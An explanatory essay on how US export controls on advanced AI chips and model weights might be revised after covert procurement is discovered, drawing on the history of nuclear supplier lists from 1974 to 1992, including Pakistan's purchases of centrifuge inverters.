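# Updating AI chip and model export controls after covert procurement is discovered

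## How export controls work and how buyers get around them

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, away from particular states and organisations without restricting most trade. Exporting states have coordinated their controls on nuclear equipment since the 1970s. The United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. Its regulations also contained a control on some AI models between January 2025 and November 2026, though officials never enforced it.

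Governments often learn, months or years late, that a buyer got around export controls by hiding who it was or why it wanted a restricted item. Officials must then decide what to change. Adding items to the restricted list is the most visible response, but it doesn't address several of the ways controls can fail.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, makes most of these decisions. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover some less sensitive military goods and a much larger class of dual-use items, those with both civilian uses and uses in weapons or other restricted programmes.

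### The instruments of control

A control list is a published list of goods, software and technology that exporters may not send abroad without a licence, or may send only on stated conditions. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code and a technical description. Entry 3A090, for example, describes advanced computing chips. BIS added it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that first restricted these chips.

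Many other entries come from supplier regimes, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree on common lists and rules and then apply them through their own laws. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a regime for dual-use goods, can take up to three years to add a new item to its lists because every member, including Russia, has to agree. The United States wrote its chip entries outside the regimes.

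A licence is official permission for a particular export. According to BIS's introductory guidance, whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. A chip that needs a licence for Shanghai may therefore need none for London. BIS can approve exports that require a licence, so the requirement is not a ban. In August 2025 it approved sales in China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

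An end-user listing imposes a licence requirement on sales to a named buyer. The main American example is the Entity List, which BIS first published in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing later widened to national security and foreign policy interests in general, according to BIS's *Entity List* page. To add an organisation, officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has taken part in activities contrary to those interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. In 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology for its support of supercomputing programmes and related nuclear activities. Once a buyer is listed, sellers need a licence for the items specified in its entry, in addition to any licences the control list already requires.

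Whether an end-use rule applies to an export depends on what the item will be used for. Since October 2022, for instance, exporters have needed a licence to supply certain items for a supercomputer in China.

A catch-all control requires a licence even for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or is told by the government, that the buyer intends it for a restricted use. *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, in the eCFR (the US government's online text of federal regulations), is the American catch-all for nuclear uses. It requires a licence to sell an ordinary industrial pump if the seller knows the pump will be used in a plant that separates uranium isotopes, unless it is going to an exempt country. Most American allies have catch-alls too, but CSIS found that these generally cover only weapons of mass destruction and military uses. They would not normally apply to a chip going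 to a commercial AI laboratory.

Catch-all controls depend on what the seller "knows". BIS (2024) explains in guidance to industry that, under the American regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer it from a seller's conscious disregard of facts or wilful avoidance of them. A company therefore cannot protect itself by declining to look. But it can still be honestly deceived, so a catch-all gives little protection against a buyer with a convincing cover story.

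An is-informed letter is a US government letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement on a named company, without a published rule. It can cover items that are not on any list. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) recounts that BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before the October rule. Under several of the end-use rules, an exporter that receives notice mid-shipment may not proceed until it has a licence. The letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor that did not receive one can go on selling. BIS also sends milder "red flag" letters, which warn a company that a customer may have re-exported goods illegally. The company must resolve the suspicion before it fills another order.

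Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can control an item made abroad if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. Chips made in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence.

### Chips, processing performance and model weights

An advanced AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is what training and running an AI model requires. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for computer graphics. Nvidia's A100 and H100 are the best-known examples from the period when the controls began. Companies connect thousands of these chips in data centres to work on a single task.

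Legally, a chip counts as advanced when it passes certain numerical thresholds. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. If the same chip can perform 2,000 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers, the result is still 16,000, so a manufacturer cannot change the score much by quoting the speed at a different precision.

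The combined score of several chips is the sum of their individual scores, according to the licensing instructions reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that mirrors the regulations. A rule on data centres that took effect on 19 November 2026 has a combined threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is the combined score of 750 of the imaginary chips.

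TPP measures only arithmetic performance. A chip's value for AI also depends on how quickly it can fetch data from memory and exchange data with other chips, so a chip with a modest TPP can still be good at some AI work. Nvidia gave the H20 fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, and optimised it for inference, which means running a trained model.

Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until an AI model performs well. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them secret and let customers use the model only through a network. The American control applied to certain advanced models whose weights were kept secret. BIS created entry 4E091 for them in January 2025. Holland & Knight's *Controls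 In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed the entry in November 2026.

### Covert procurement and its lawful neighbours

Covert procurement means obtaining controlled or sensitive items while hiding the real buyer, destination or use. The deception may happen before the sale, as when an intermediary places an order for a buyer that could not get a licence itself, or afterwards, when a customer moves the goods on. Diversion means moving an item from its declared buyer, place or use to an undeclared one. Licensing officials treat a record of such conduct as a reason for caution. Under the nuclear rule, one factor they consider is whether the buyer has engaged in "clandestine or illegal procurement activities".

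Buying an item that is not on a control list can still be covert procurement. Catch-all controls depend on what the seller knows about how the item will be used, so a weapons programme that wants ordinary pumps has a motive to lie about what they are for, and that lie makes the purchase covert.

Two lawful acts can resemble evasion because they can also give a restricted country much of the capability that a control was meant to deny it. The first is buying an uncontrolled substitute. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which Chinese companies could lawfully buy until the controls were extended to cover them in October 2023.

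The second is for the seller to design a product that falls just under a threshold, and the H800 is an example of this too. According to the Congressional Research Service, after BIS controlled the A100 and H100, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. BIS later judged that these slower versions, which complied with the rule as written, offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

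Officials can learn more about chips redesigned to comply with the controls than about covert procurement. Companies sell redesigned chips openly, so the government can read the specifications and judge how far the control threshold fell short. Officials know about covert procurement only from the cases that somebody uncovered.

For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips appeared to be free to rent time on them in other countries. In November 2026, BIS took the position that its rules had prohibited this since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats that claim with open disbelief, since the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service. Companies that rented chips in good faith were hardly engaged in covert procurement, even if a court eventually agrees with BIS.

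### Six gaps that a discovery can reveal

When officials find that a buyer has obtained something it should not have, the reason may be that the item is not on the control list. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits alongside the processor in many AI chips, was not listed until December 2024, more than two years after BIS controlled the chips themselves. An is-informed letter or a catch-all may cover an unlisted item for a while, but only for the companies that receive the letter or the uses the catch-all names.

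An entry can also set its threshold too high to cover an item, as happened with the A800 and H800. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the relevant paragraphs of entry 3A090 with a test that took account of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which relates computing power to chip size.

BIS can close both of these gaps by adding an entry to the list or changing a threshold. In the other four, the item is already listed with an adequate threshold, so another entry would not change where it may go, who may have it, how people may use it or whether anyone checks.

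One of the four is a destination the controls do not cover. As the United States tightened its rules on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, importing far more than the size of their economies would suggest. Much of that trade may have supplied data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers, and some of the chips may have been sent on to China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for those four countries and Brazil, citing a higher than normal risk of diversion. It exempts companies with American headquarters or parents.

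An Entity List listing traditionally applied only to the organisation it named, so legally distinct subsidiaries were not covered unless they were listed too. In September 2025, BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed parties. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. BIS suspended the rule two months later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

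The ownership gap is narrower for advanced chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply them to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Even a strict ownership test can miss a business that has been sold. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly transferred research teams and chip design capabilities with it. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

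Buyers can also use chips or a model over a network without taking possession of them, which is known as remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that supplying computing capacity fell outside the regulations because the provider, in BIS's view, sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. Better drafting of the chip's control-list entry would not have closed this gap. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as aligning the treatment of remote use with the controls on physical shipment. The rule restricts end use, so an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than the threshold amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also applies when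 a data centre changes its customers after delivery.

Finally, the rule may be adequate but poorly enforced. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million to resolve charges that it had sold design tools to the National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015, so no new entry was needed to make those sales illegal. Earlier detection might have stopped them, but that depends on investigators, inspections and penalties large enough to make companies check their customers. BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China, the country that matters most here. A longer list could make matters worse if the same number of officials had to watch more kinds of goods.

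Some cases fit more than one diagnosis. Suppose a dealer buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia, at a time when BIS requires no licence for that sale, and secretly ships them to China. One could fairly call this a failure of enforcement, because the shipment to China already needed a licence. One could also call it a gap in the destinations covered, and require a licence for the first sale, when American investigators can still easily reach the exporter. BIS did this for the five countries in November 2026. The technical description of the chip can stay the same under either diagnosis.

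## What separates an integral item from an enabling one

If a discovery shows that a control list is too short, officials have to decide how far beyond the core of a capability to extend it. A gas centrifuge, the fast-spinning machine that separates uranium isotopes, is at the core of uranium enrichment, while the building around it is not. Officials find it hard to classify the goods in between, which include pumps, valves, special steels and power supplies.

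An integral item, such as a centrifuge or an advanced AI chip, is at the core of the controlled capability. An enabling item is a good or service that helps someone make, run or obtain an integral item. It has ordinary uses, and a buyer who can't get it can often use something else. Ordinary uses and available substitutes usually go together, but some items have only one of the two, which makes them difficult to classify.

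### "Especially designed or prepared"

The nuclear version of this distinction comes from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Article III.2 prohibits members from supplying countries that lack nuclear weapons with equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material, unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. Special fissionable material means plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that a country has not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

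Whether an item fits the phrase depends on what its maker designed it for. A vessel built for a reactor qualifies, but an ordinary industrial pump does not, even if an enrichment plant needs one. The treaty does not define the phrase, however, and suppliers disagreed about which equipment they had promised to restrict, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993) by Strulak, a Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting.

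A committee of exporting states under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, met in Vienna from 1971 to settle the matter. Its members agreed on a list of qualifying items, which the IAEA circulated in September 1974 (Zangger Committee, 2026). Suppliers call it the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. It now covers reactors and certain materials for them, as well as equipment for enriching uranium, making fuel, reprocessing spent fuel and producing heavy water.

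Most trigger-list equipment has no use outside the nuclear industry, but "especially designed or prepared" does not mean military. A centrifuge that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and Article III.2 concerns exports for peaceful purposes.

The phrase works less well for materials. Nobody can tell from a block of very pure graphite whether its maker meant it for a reactor. In 2020 the committee clarified that nuclear-grade graphite is exempt from the control if it isn't intended for a reactor, and in November 2025 it did much the same for heavy water and deuterium. An exporter of these materials therefore has to know how the customer plans to use them, which is the same knowledge a catch-all control depends on.

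### The grey area

British officials used the term "grey area" for goods that the treaty phrase does not cover. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, quotes an official who in January 1979 described such items as those "with respectable uses, usually outside the nuclear field, as well as more sensitive uses". These were later called dual-use items.

The official thought Britain would seriously penalise its own exporters if it treated every such export as meant for a sensitive use, but that some goods would end up in a weapons programme if it accepted every reasonable explanation of what a customer wanted them for.

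The British definition describes what an item can be used for, but not how much a weapons programme would lose without it. A programme might be able to replace one grey-area item within a week and be stuck for years without another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) come closer to addressing this by covering items that "could make a major contribution" to, among other things, a nuclear explosive activity, but an item can make a major contribution and still have good substitutes.

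### Two questions that need separate answers

Whether the maker produced an item for the restricted purpose is a separate question from whether a buyer can achieve that purpose without it. The nuclear lists include some specially designed parts that are dispensable and some ordinary parts that are essential.

Some of the stationary parts inside a centrifuge are specially designed but easy to replace. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines*, which contain the group's trigger list, state that these parts "are not difficult to fabricate" and do not need unique materials. A country that cannot import them can probably make them. They are still worth listing, though perhaps more as a source of information than as a way to deny anyone the goods. A centrifuge plant needs a large number of them, so a big order is a good sign of what the customer is building.

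The high-frequency inverter is the opposite case, and a harder one. An inverter, also called a frequency changer, is a power supply that changes the frequency of an alternating current. Centrifuges need one because the rotor has to spin very fast and steadily. The motor is usually synchronous, so its speed follows the frequency of the current. Mains electricity alternates 50 or 60 times a second, while the trigger list describes centrifuge motors that run at 600 hertz (cycles per second) or more.

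Inverters also run lifts and many other electrically driven machines. Only some reach the frequencies a centrifuge needs, but even those can be ordinary industrial products. Pakistan sought them in the 1970s for its enrichment programme. Such an inverter is an enabling item on the design question but looks almost integral on the replacement question, because a centrifuge of this kind will not run without a power supply that does the same job.

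"Without it" can mean two things. A centrifuge programme needs the function that an inverter performs, but it may not need any particular company's inverter. According to Stewart, British officials in 1978 thought that several countries, including Pakistan, could make suitable inverters if they wished. A useful answer to the replacement question therefore includes who else could supply the item, how long a substitute would take to make and how much worse it would be.

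Suppliers now include the inverter, or frequency changer, on two control lists. The trigger list covers frequency changers especially designed or prepared for centrifuge motors, with an output of 600 hertz or more and frequency control better than 0.2%. The dual-use list, in the version published as the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.11/Part 2*, has an entry for frequency changers not on the trigger list. According to a note to that entry, products sold as generators, AC power supplies or variable speed motor drives may meet its technical criteria.

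Japanese export guidance from JMCTI, a machinery trade body, makes the same division. One part of the Japanese rule covers frequency changers used exclusively for centrifuges, and the other covers those that would work in a centrifuge but were not designed for one. In both cases, exporters are to classify a product by the values its manufacturer guarantees in specifications and catalogues.

The second listing replaces the maker's purpose with a performance threshold. A customs officer can check a frequency more easily than an intention, but a threshold also catches innocent products that happen to exceed it and gives manufacturers a reason to sell products just below it. The dual-use list partly addresses the second problem by also covering software and encryption keys that would raise an uncontrolled inverter's performance to the controlled level.

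This step would have been difficult with a list tied to the treaty phrase. Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee in 1981, but Stewart finds that the results were limited because the committee's mandate was to interpret what counts as specially designed for nuclear use.

### The two questions applied to AI

For AI, the answer to the design question depends on how one describes the purpose. Nvidia designed the H100 to train and run AI models, but not for the Chinese armed forces. The treaty avoids a similar problem by referring to a technical activity, the processing or production of fissionable material, instead of to bombs. If the purpose for AI is also defined as a technical activity, training or running advanced models, the two questions have roughly the following answers.

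| Item | Did the maker design it for advanced AI? | Can a buyer train or run advanced AI without it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Largely, though they also do scientific computing | Only with a larger number of weaker chips, or by renting | Integral |
| High-bandwidth memory | Partly; other fast processors use it too | Yes, with slower memory and a loss of performance | Enabling, but hard to replace |
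| Servers | Only some models | No, but many companies can build one | Enabling |
| Networking equipment | Only the fastest types | Yes for small jobs; large training runs need fast links | Enabling |
| Chipmaking tools | No; they make many kinds of chip | Yes, while the buyer can get finished chips | Enabling, but some are very hard to replace |
| Parts for chipmaking tools | No; some suit only one tool, others are ordinary valves or pumps | Yes, while the tools keep running or finished chips are available | Enabling |
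| Chip design software | No; engineers use it for many kinds of chip | Yes, while the buyer can get finished chips | Enabling |
| Rented computing | Partly; some providers specialise in AI | Yes, if the buyer owns enough chips | Enabling |
| Model weights | Yes; they are the trained model | Yes, by training another model or using published weights | Integral |
| Access to a running model | Yes, though usually for the general public | Yes, with another model | Enabling |

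High-bandwidth memory is the closest match to the inverter. It has other uses, but an AI chip without it is much less useful for many tasks, which helps explain why BIS added it to the list in December 2024. One could even call it part of the chip, since manufacturers put the two in the same package. How it is classified matters less than how easily a buyer could replace it, and a buyer would struggle to find anything as good.

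Nvidia's A800 gives some evidence about how much networking performance a buyer can give up. Its link between chips was a third slower than the A100's, yet BIS judged the chip nearly as good for training. A fast link is useful, but a buyer could evidently manage with a somewhat slower one. Officials can't judge this from a product's description alone, because they have to know how engineers would work around the loss.

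Whether chipmaking tools count as integral or enabling depends on how well other controls work. A Chinese company that can buy or smuggle finished chips doesn't need a lithography machine, the tool that prints circuit patterns on silicon. If the controls on chips become effective, making chips at home may be the only route left, and the machine becomes much more important. The same is true of design software and of spare parts for the tools. Because controlling one item well makes its alternatives more valuable, officials have a reason to lengthen the control list even when nobody has broken the rules.

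Rented computing can replace ownership of the integral item. A customer that rents 1,000 chips can train a model on them much as an owner can, for as long as the provider allows it. A customer with access only to a running model can use its answers, but has neither the weights nor the general computing power to train another model. Calling both services "enabling" is accurate, but it can understate the importance of rented computing.

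### A commercial product at the core

Several writers have compared AI chips with nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", partly because both take intricate processes and significant resources to make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead likens chips to uranium and training a model to enrichment, so the finished model corresponds to enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same comparison as the 2024 paper.

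Which item is integral depends on which of these analogies is used. If a chip is like enriched uranium, it is the dangerous item itself. If it is like the uranium fed into an enrichment plant, it is an input, and the model is the dangerous item. A centrifuge may be a better comparison than either, because training doesn't use up a chip, so its owner can produce one model after another with it. On that view, both chips and weights are integral, the chips as the means of production and the weights as the product.

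These comparisons are all strongest on the replacement question. Advanced chips are hard to make, and few companies can make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites a finding that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, and suggests that controls on computing may have an advantage in this respect. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which chip manufacturing is concentrated enough to support such controls is getting shorter.

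The analogy is much weaker on the design question. Chip companies sell the controlled product itself in large numbers to cloud providers, commercial laboratories and universities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a highly capable model. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which is about military uses of AI, goes further and argues that AI systems contain no distinct hardware or software that governments could restrict without impeding ordinary computing.

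That goes too far for chips, because a performance threshold can exempt phones and most laptops. But it is right that no threshold distinguishes a military customer from a commercial one. Watching a data centre from outside may not help much either, because, as Ansari notes, power consumption alone does not show whether a facility is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

Neither nuclear nor chip controls began with a purely military core. The nuclear trigger list included goods used in civilian power stations from the start. Unlike chips, though, those goods mostly stay within one industry, which has few customers and which inspectors already visit. A supplier can sell a reactor on condition that the IAEA checks what happens to the fuel. No international inspectorate does this for chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the technical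 methods for monitoring uranium would not work for them.

### What the nuclear precedent can predict

Chip lists will plausibly grow longer, as nuclear lists did, but that prediction isn't very informative. They can't follow quite the same path, in which officials start with core items and add ordinary goods as buyers exploit the gaps. Nuclear suppliers first listed items made for nuclear use and only later added ordinary items chosen for their performance, whereas the American chip controls used performance thresholds from the beginning. According to Ansari, the restrictions of October 2022 and October 2023 also extended to chipmaking equipment, so some enabling items were on the list early.

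The chip list could grow faster than the nuclear lists did because it is based on performance. The phrase "especially designed or prepared" gave nuclear suppliers a place to stop adding items, even if it was the wrong place. A performance-based list has no such boundary, and there is always a slightly weaker chip or another component to consider. BIS extended its controls from chips to memory in a little over two years, whereas nuclear suppliers took about 18 years to get from the trigger list to a common dual-use list. But those 18 years are a poor guide to how long widening naturally takes. Stewart attributes much of the delay to France's refusal to accept stricter safeguards conditions, after which the suppliers stopped meeting.

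Commercial resistance could slow additions to the chip list. The British official of 1979 worried that controls on grey-area goods would hurt trade. With chips, controls on even the core items hurt trade, because those are the products manufacturers most want to sell. Each further addition therefore affects companies that already have a reason to object.

The nuclear precedent is a good guide only if chip controls are being updated for the same reason. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that the guidelines were created because a country had acquired dual-use items outside the existing controls and used them to build items on the trigger list. The precedent applies if BIS adds an enabling item after discovering that buyers used it to get around the controls on chips, but not if BIS is responding to a lawful redesign such as the H800 or to a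 new technology that nobody has yet bought covertly.

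## How nuclear suppliers widened their lists from 1974 to 1992

Exporting states agreed on their first common list of nuclear equipment in 1974 and their first of dual-use goods in 1992. Britain had reason to suspect as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying ordinary industrial goods for an enrichment plant, so about sixteen years passed between the first signs and a common response. Poor detection explains some of that delay, but suppliers also disagreed about what to demand of their customers, and they did not meet for most of the period.

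### The trigger list and India's test

The Zangger Committee published its trigger list in September 1974 with three conditions of export, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* The buyer had to promise not to use the item in a nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards and impose the same conditions on anyone to whom it re-exported the item. The safeguards covered only the exported item and the nuclear material it produced, so a country could import a reactor under safeguards and build another without them.

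The list was also vague. Carlton Thorne, an American official who later chaired the negotiations on dual-use goods, told a Nuclear Suppliers Group seminar (1997) that it named types of plant and covered equipment specially designed for them, but without specifying what that equipment was. And it did not apply to France, a major exporter that had not joined the NPT.

On 18 May 1974, while the committee was finishing its work, India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor without safeguards, partly because the two countries made the deal before the IAEA existed. Stewart attributes the device to material and technology imported outside safeguards. The weakness was in the conditions of the sale, and a longer list would hardly have helped, since a reactor is one of the most obvious core items.

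### The London meetings

Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, discussed a meeting of nuclear suppliers with his staff that July. The United States then invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The seven began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the London Club, and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France joined but made clear from the outset that it would not agree to any institutions to formalise the group's decisions.

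The group soon settled on a trigger list, which was the Zangger list with a few additions, mainly plants and equipment for producing heavy water. It also agreed on guidelines that called for physical protection of nuclear material and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Both technologies can produce material for a bomb, and reprocessing does so by separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Where members disagreed, they usually adopted the weaker wording. Thorne recalls that suppliers were to "encourage" buyers to accept multinational enrichment and reprocessing plants, because the group could not agree on "require".

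The suppliers' hardest disagreement was over full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear activities, not only the imported items. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted to make them a condition of supply. By September 1975, according to Stewart, Britain thought that four of the seven suppliers supported this and that two others would go along if France did. France refused because it considered the NPT discriminatory and didn't want its export policy to depend on a treaty it had rejected. It was willing to harmonise rules so that suppliers could not win orders by asking for weaker safeguards, but it did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the West's Cold War embargo regime, in which any member could veto another's exports.

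Britain looked for a way around this. Under one scheme, any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards, so inspections would gradually spread through, or "contaminate", the buyer's nuclear industry. American officials expected France to find this almost as unattractive. They hoped the prospect would push France towards a compromise, but it didn't.

Eight more states joined in 1976 and 1977, and all fifteen accepted the guidelines in September 1977. The IAEA published them the following February. Members had wanted to keep their work secret, but press leaks had already made that difficult, and exporters could not comply with rules they had never seen. After the September meeting, the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

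### Pakistan buys inverters

Pakistan was already buying goods that the new guidelines did not cover. In 1974, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had given his government centrifuge designs from Urenco, a multinational European enrichment company. He returned home the next year to run the enrichment programme and used his contacts among Urenco's suppliers to buy equipment. Stewart finds that his buyers concentrated on dual-use goods because governments already controlled items made specifically for nuclear use.

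In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan wanted inverters from the British arm of Emerson, an American electrical company. The stated user was an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. According to a British embassy note of March 1978, there were "reasons at the time to suspect" that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant, but officials could find no power in British law to stop the export, so they let it go ahead.

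Emerson then received a second enquiry, for inverters with a slightly different specification, which made technical experts in London more confident that Pakistan wanted them for centrifuges. In its note, the embassy asked whether Washington thought the trigger list covered inverters. In *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, Allen Locke (1978) reported to his superior at the State Department that he had told the British that inverters might fall within the spirit of the list, if not its letter. He also said that the United States had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges. Locke thought the matter would fit a "gray area" item that his government had proposed for the suppliers' agenda, but the suppliers never held the meeting at which they might have discussed it.

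Britain first closed a narrower gap by requiring a licence for equipment specially designed for centrifuge plants. Hansard (1978), the official record of the British Parliament, shows that an MP asked in July 1978 about inverters that a German company called TEAM had bought for Pakistan. The government answered that such specially designed equipment had not needed a licence at the time of that purchase, but now did. The new rule did not clearly cover the inverters, because their maker, Emerson, could say that it had not designed them for centrifuges. A Foreign Office paper, summarised in an online archive as *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), states that the patented features of Emerson's design were not specific to centrifuges.

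The same paper casts doubt on whether a ban would work. Pakistan had inverters from the earlier contract, engineers who could repair them and enough information to have an ordinary electronics company make more. The Foreign Office accepted much of this. *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises its view that delaying the programme might be the best available outcome.

In October 1978 the Department of Trade told the Foreign Secretary that it still had reservations about how effective export controls would be in this case and worried about their effect on non-nuclear trade. It accepted the controls because nobody had found another practicable way to stop the order, which *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) puts at £1.25 million for twelve large inverters. It assumed that officials would refuse future licences only if the inverters could be used with centrifuges and probably would be.

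Ministers decided to require a licence for inverters and then refuse one for the Pakistani order. *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023) records advice to describe this to Pakistan as a general control on frequency changers and to leave out Britain's specific suspicions. The control took effect on 9 November 1978 and, according to Hansard (1979), covered inverters with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz, whatever their destination. Part of the order had already shipped by then. An MP claimed in July 1979 that Emerson had sent a third of the order, and the minister who replied did not dispute the figure.

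### Asking other suppliers to follow

A British ban was of limited use if Pakistan could buy the same goods in Germany or Switzerland. Britain therefore first approached the five governments whose companies it believed made suitable inverters: the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. It then approached six more whose companies probably could make them: Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy. The list of countries that might be able to make them was longer still and included several that Britain and the United States did not want to alert. The State Department's *Pakistan Proliferation Problem* (1978) explains that some of the "nuclear threshold states", which were close to having a weapons capability, might refuse to cooperate or might tell Pakistan.

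According to Stewart, Britain approached these governments individually because France preferred informal contacts to formal approaches through the suppliers' group, and because British diplomats feared that the Soviet Union, a member of the group, would use the information to draw Pakistan closer to Moscow.

The United States ran a parallel campaign, sending its first démarche, a formal diplomatic message, to twelve governments on 4 November 1978. It mainly concerned a reprocessing plant at Chashma that France had stopped helping Pakistan to build, but it also mentioned the inverters. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*, a guide to declassified American cables, describes the replies. Canada and Japan expressed surprise. The Dutch foreign minister promised full cooperation, understandably, since Khan had stolen centrifuge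 technology from the Netherlands. A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan had such intentions and called his country's controls "more than adequate", though Pakistan had already made significant purchases there.

Swedish officials worried instead about how to control goods that were not on the trigger list. A State Department cable later that month reports that Britain suspected Sweden might not act without more specific information. Such a request was reasonable, since Britain and the United States were asking Sweden to turn away business based on their intelligence.

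By August 1981 the United States had sent about 300 démarches. An official at its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that month that the resulting controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by two years. The official listed equipment that never arrived, including centrifuge rotors from Switzerland, but admitted that about 1,000 centrifuge bellows from France had got through. West Germany stopped inverter exports only after repeated démarches. The two-year estimate deserves some caution, because the agency had helped prepare the démarches and nobody could observe how fast the programme would have moved without them. The CIA had warned in December 1978 that Pakistan might still obtain the main components it lacked.

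In 1981 Britain tried a more systematic approach, proposing that the Zangger Committee control exports of centrifuge components. Britain argued that the committee had more members than the suppliers' group and drew its authority from the NPT, so developing countries would find it harder to dismiss as a club of nuclear haves. Stewart also sees signs that Britain wanted to pressure Switzerland, the home of Professor Zangger and some of Pakistan's suppliers.

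Thorne and Stewart judge the result differently. Thorne counts it as a success, because by 1984 the committee had replaced its vague reference to centrifuge equipment with a detailed list, and it then did the same for reprocessing and for gaseous diffusion, another way of enriching uranium. Stewart emphasises the limits of these measures, because the committee's mandate did not cover dual-use goods. The committee's experts identified many such goods, called them the "second track" and urged governments to make their best efforts to control them, which Thorne calls "an ineffective approach".

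### Iraq and the revival of the group

Iraq also bought ordinary industrial goods on a large scale for a secret weapons programme. Strulak, who chaired the suppliers' 1992 meeting, writes that many members of the group had exported "vast amounts" of materials, equipment and technology that Iraq used in the programme. He writes that buyers of this kind looked for the country with the weakest rules on dual-use goods, lied about what the goods were for and shipped them through third countries. Stewart considers Iraq's methods similar to Pakistan's.

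Unlike Pakistan, Iraq belonged to the NPT. It had therefore already accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, the condition that Britain and the United States had spent the 1970s trying to obtain. These safeguards did little about plants that Iraq never declared, and they gave suppliers no reason to question an order for a machine tool.

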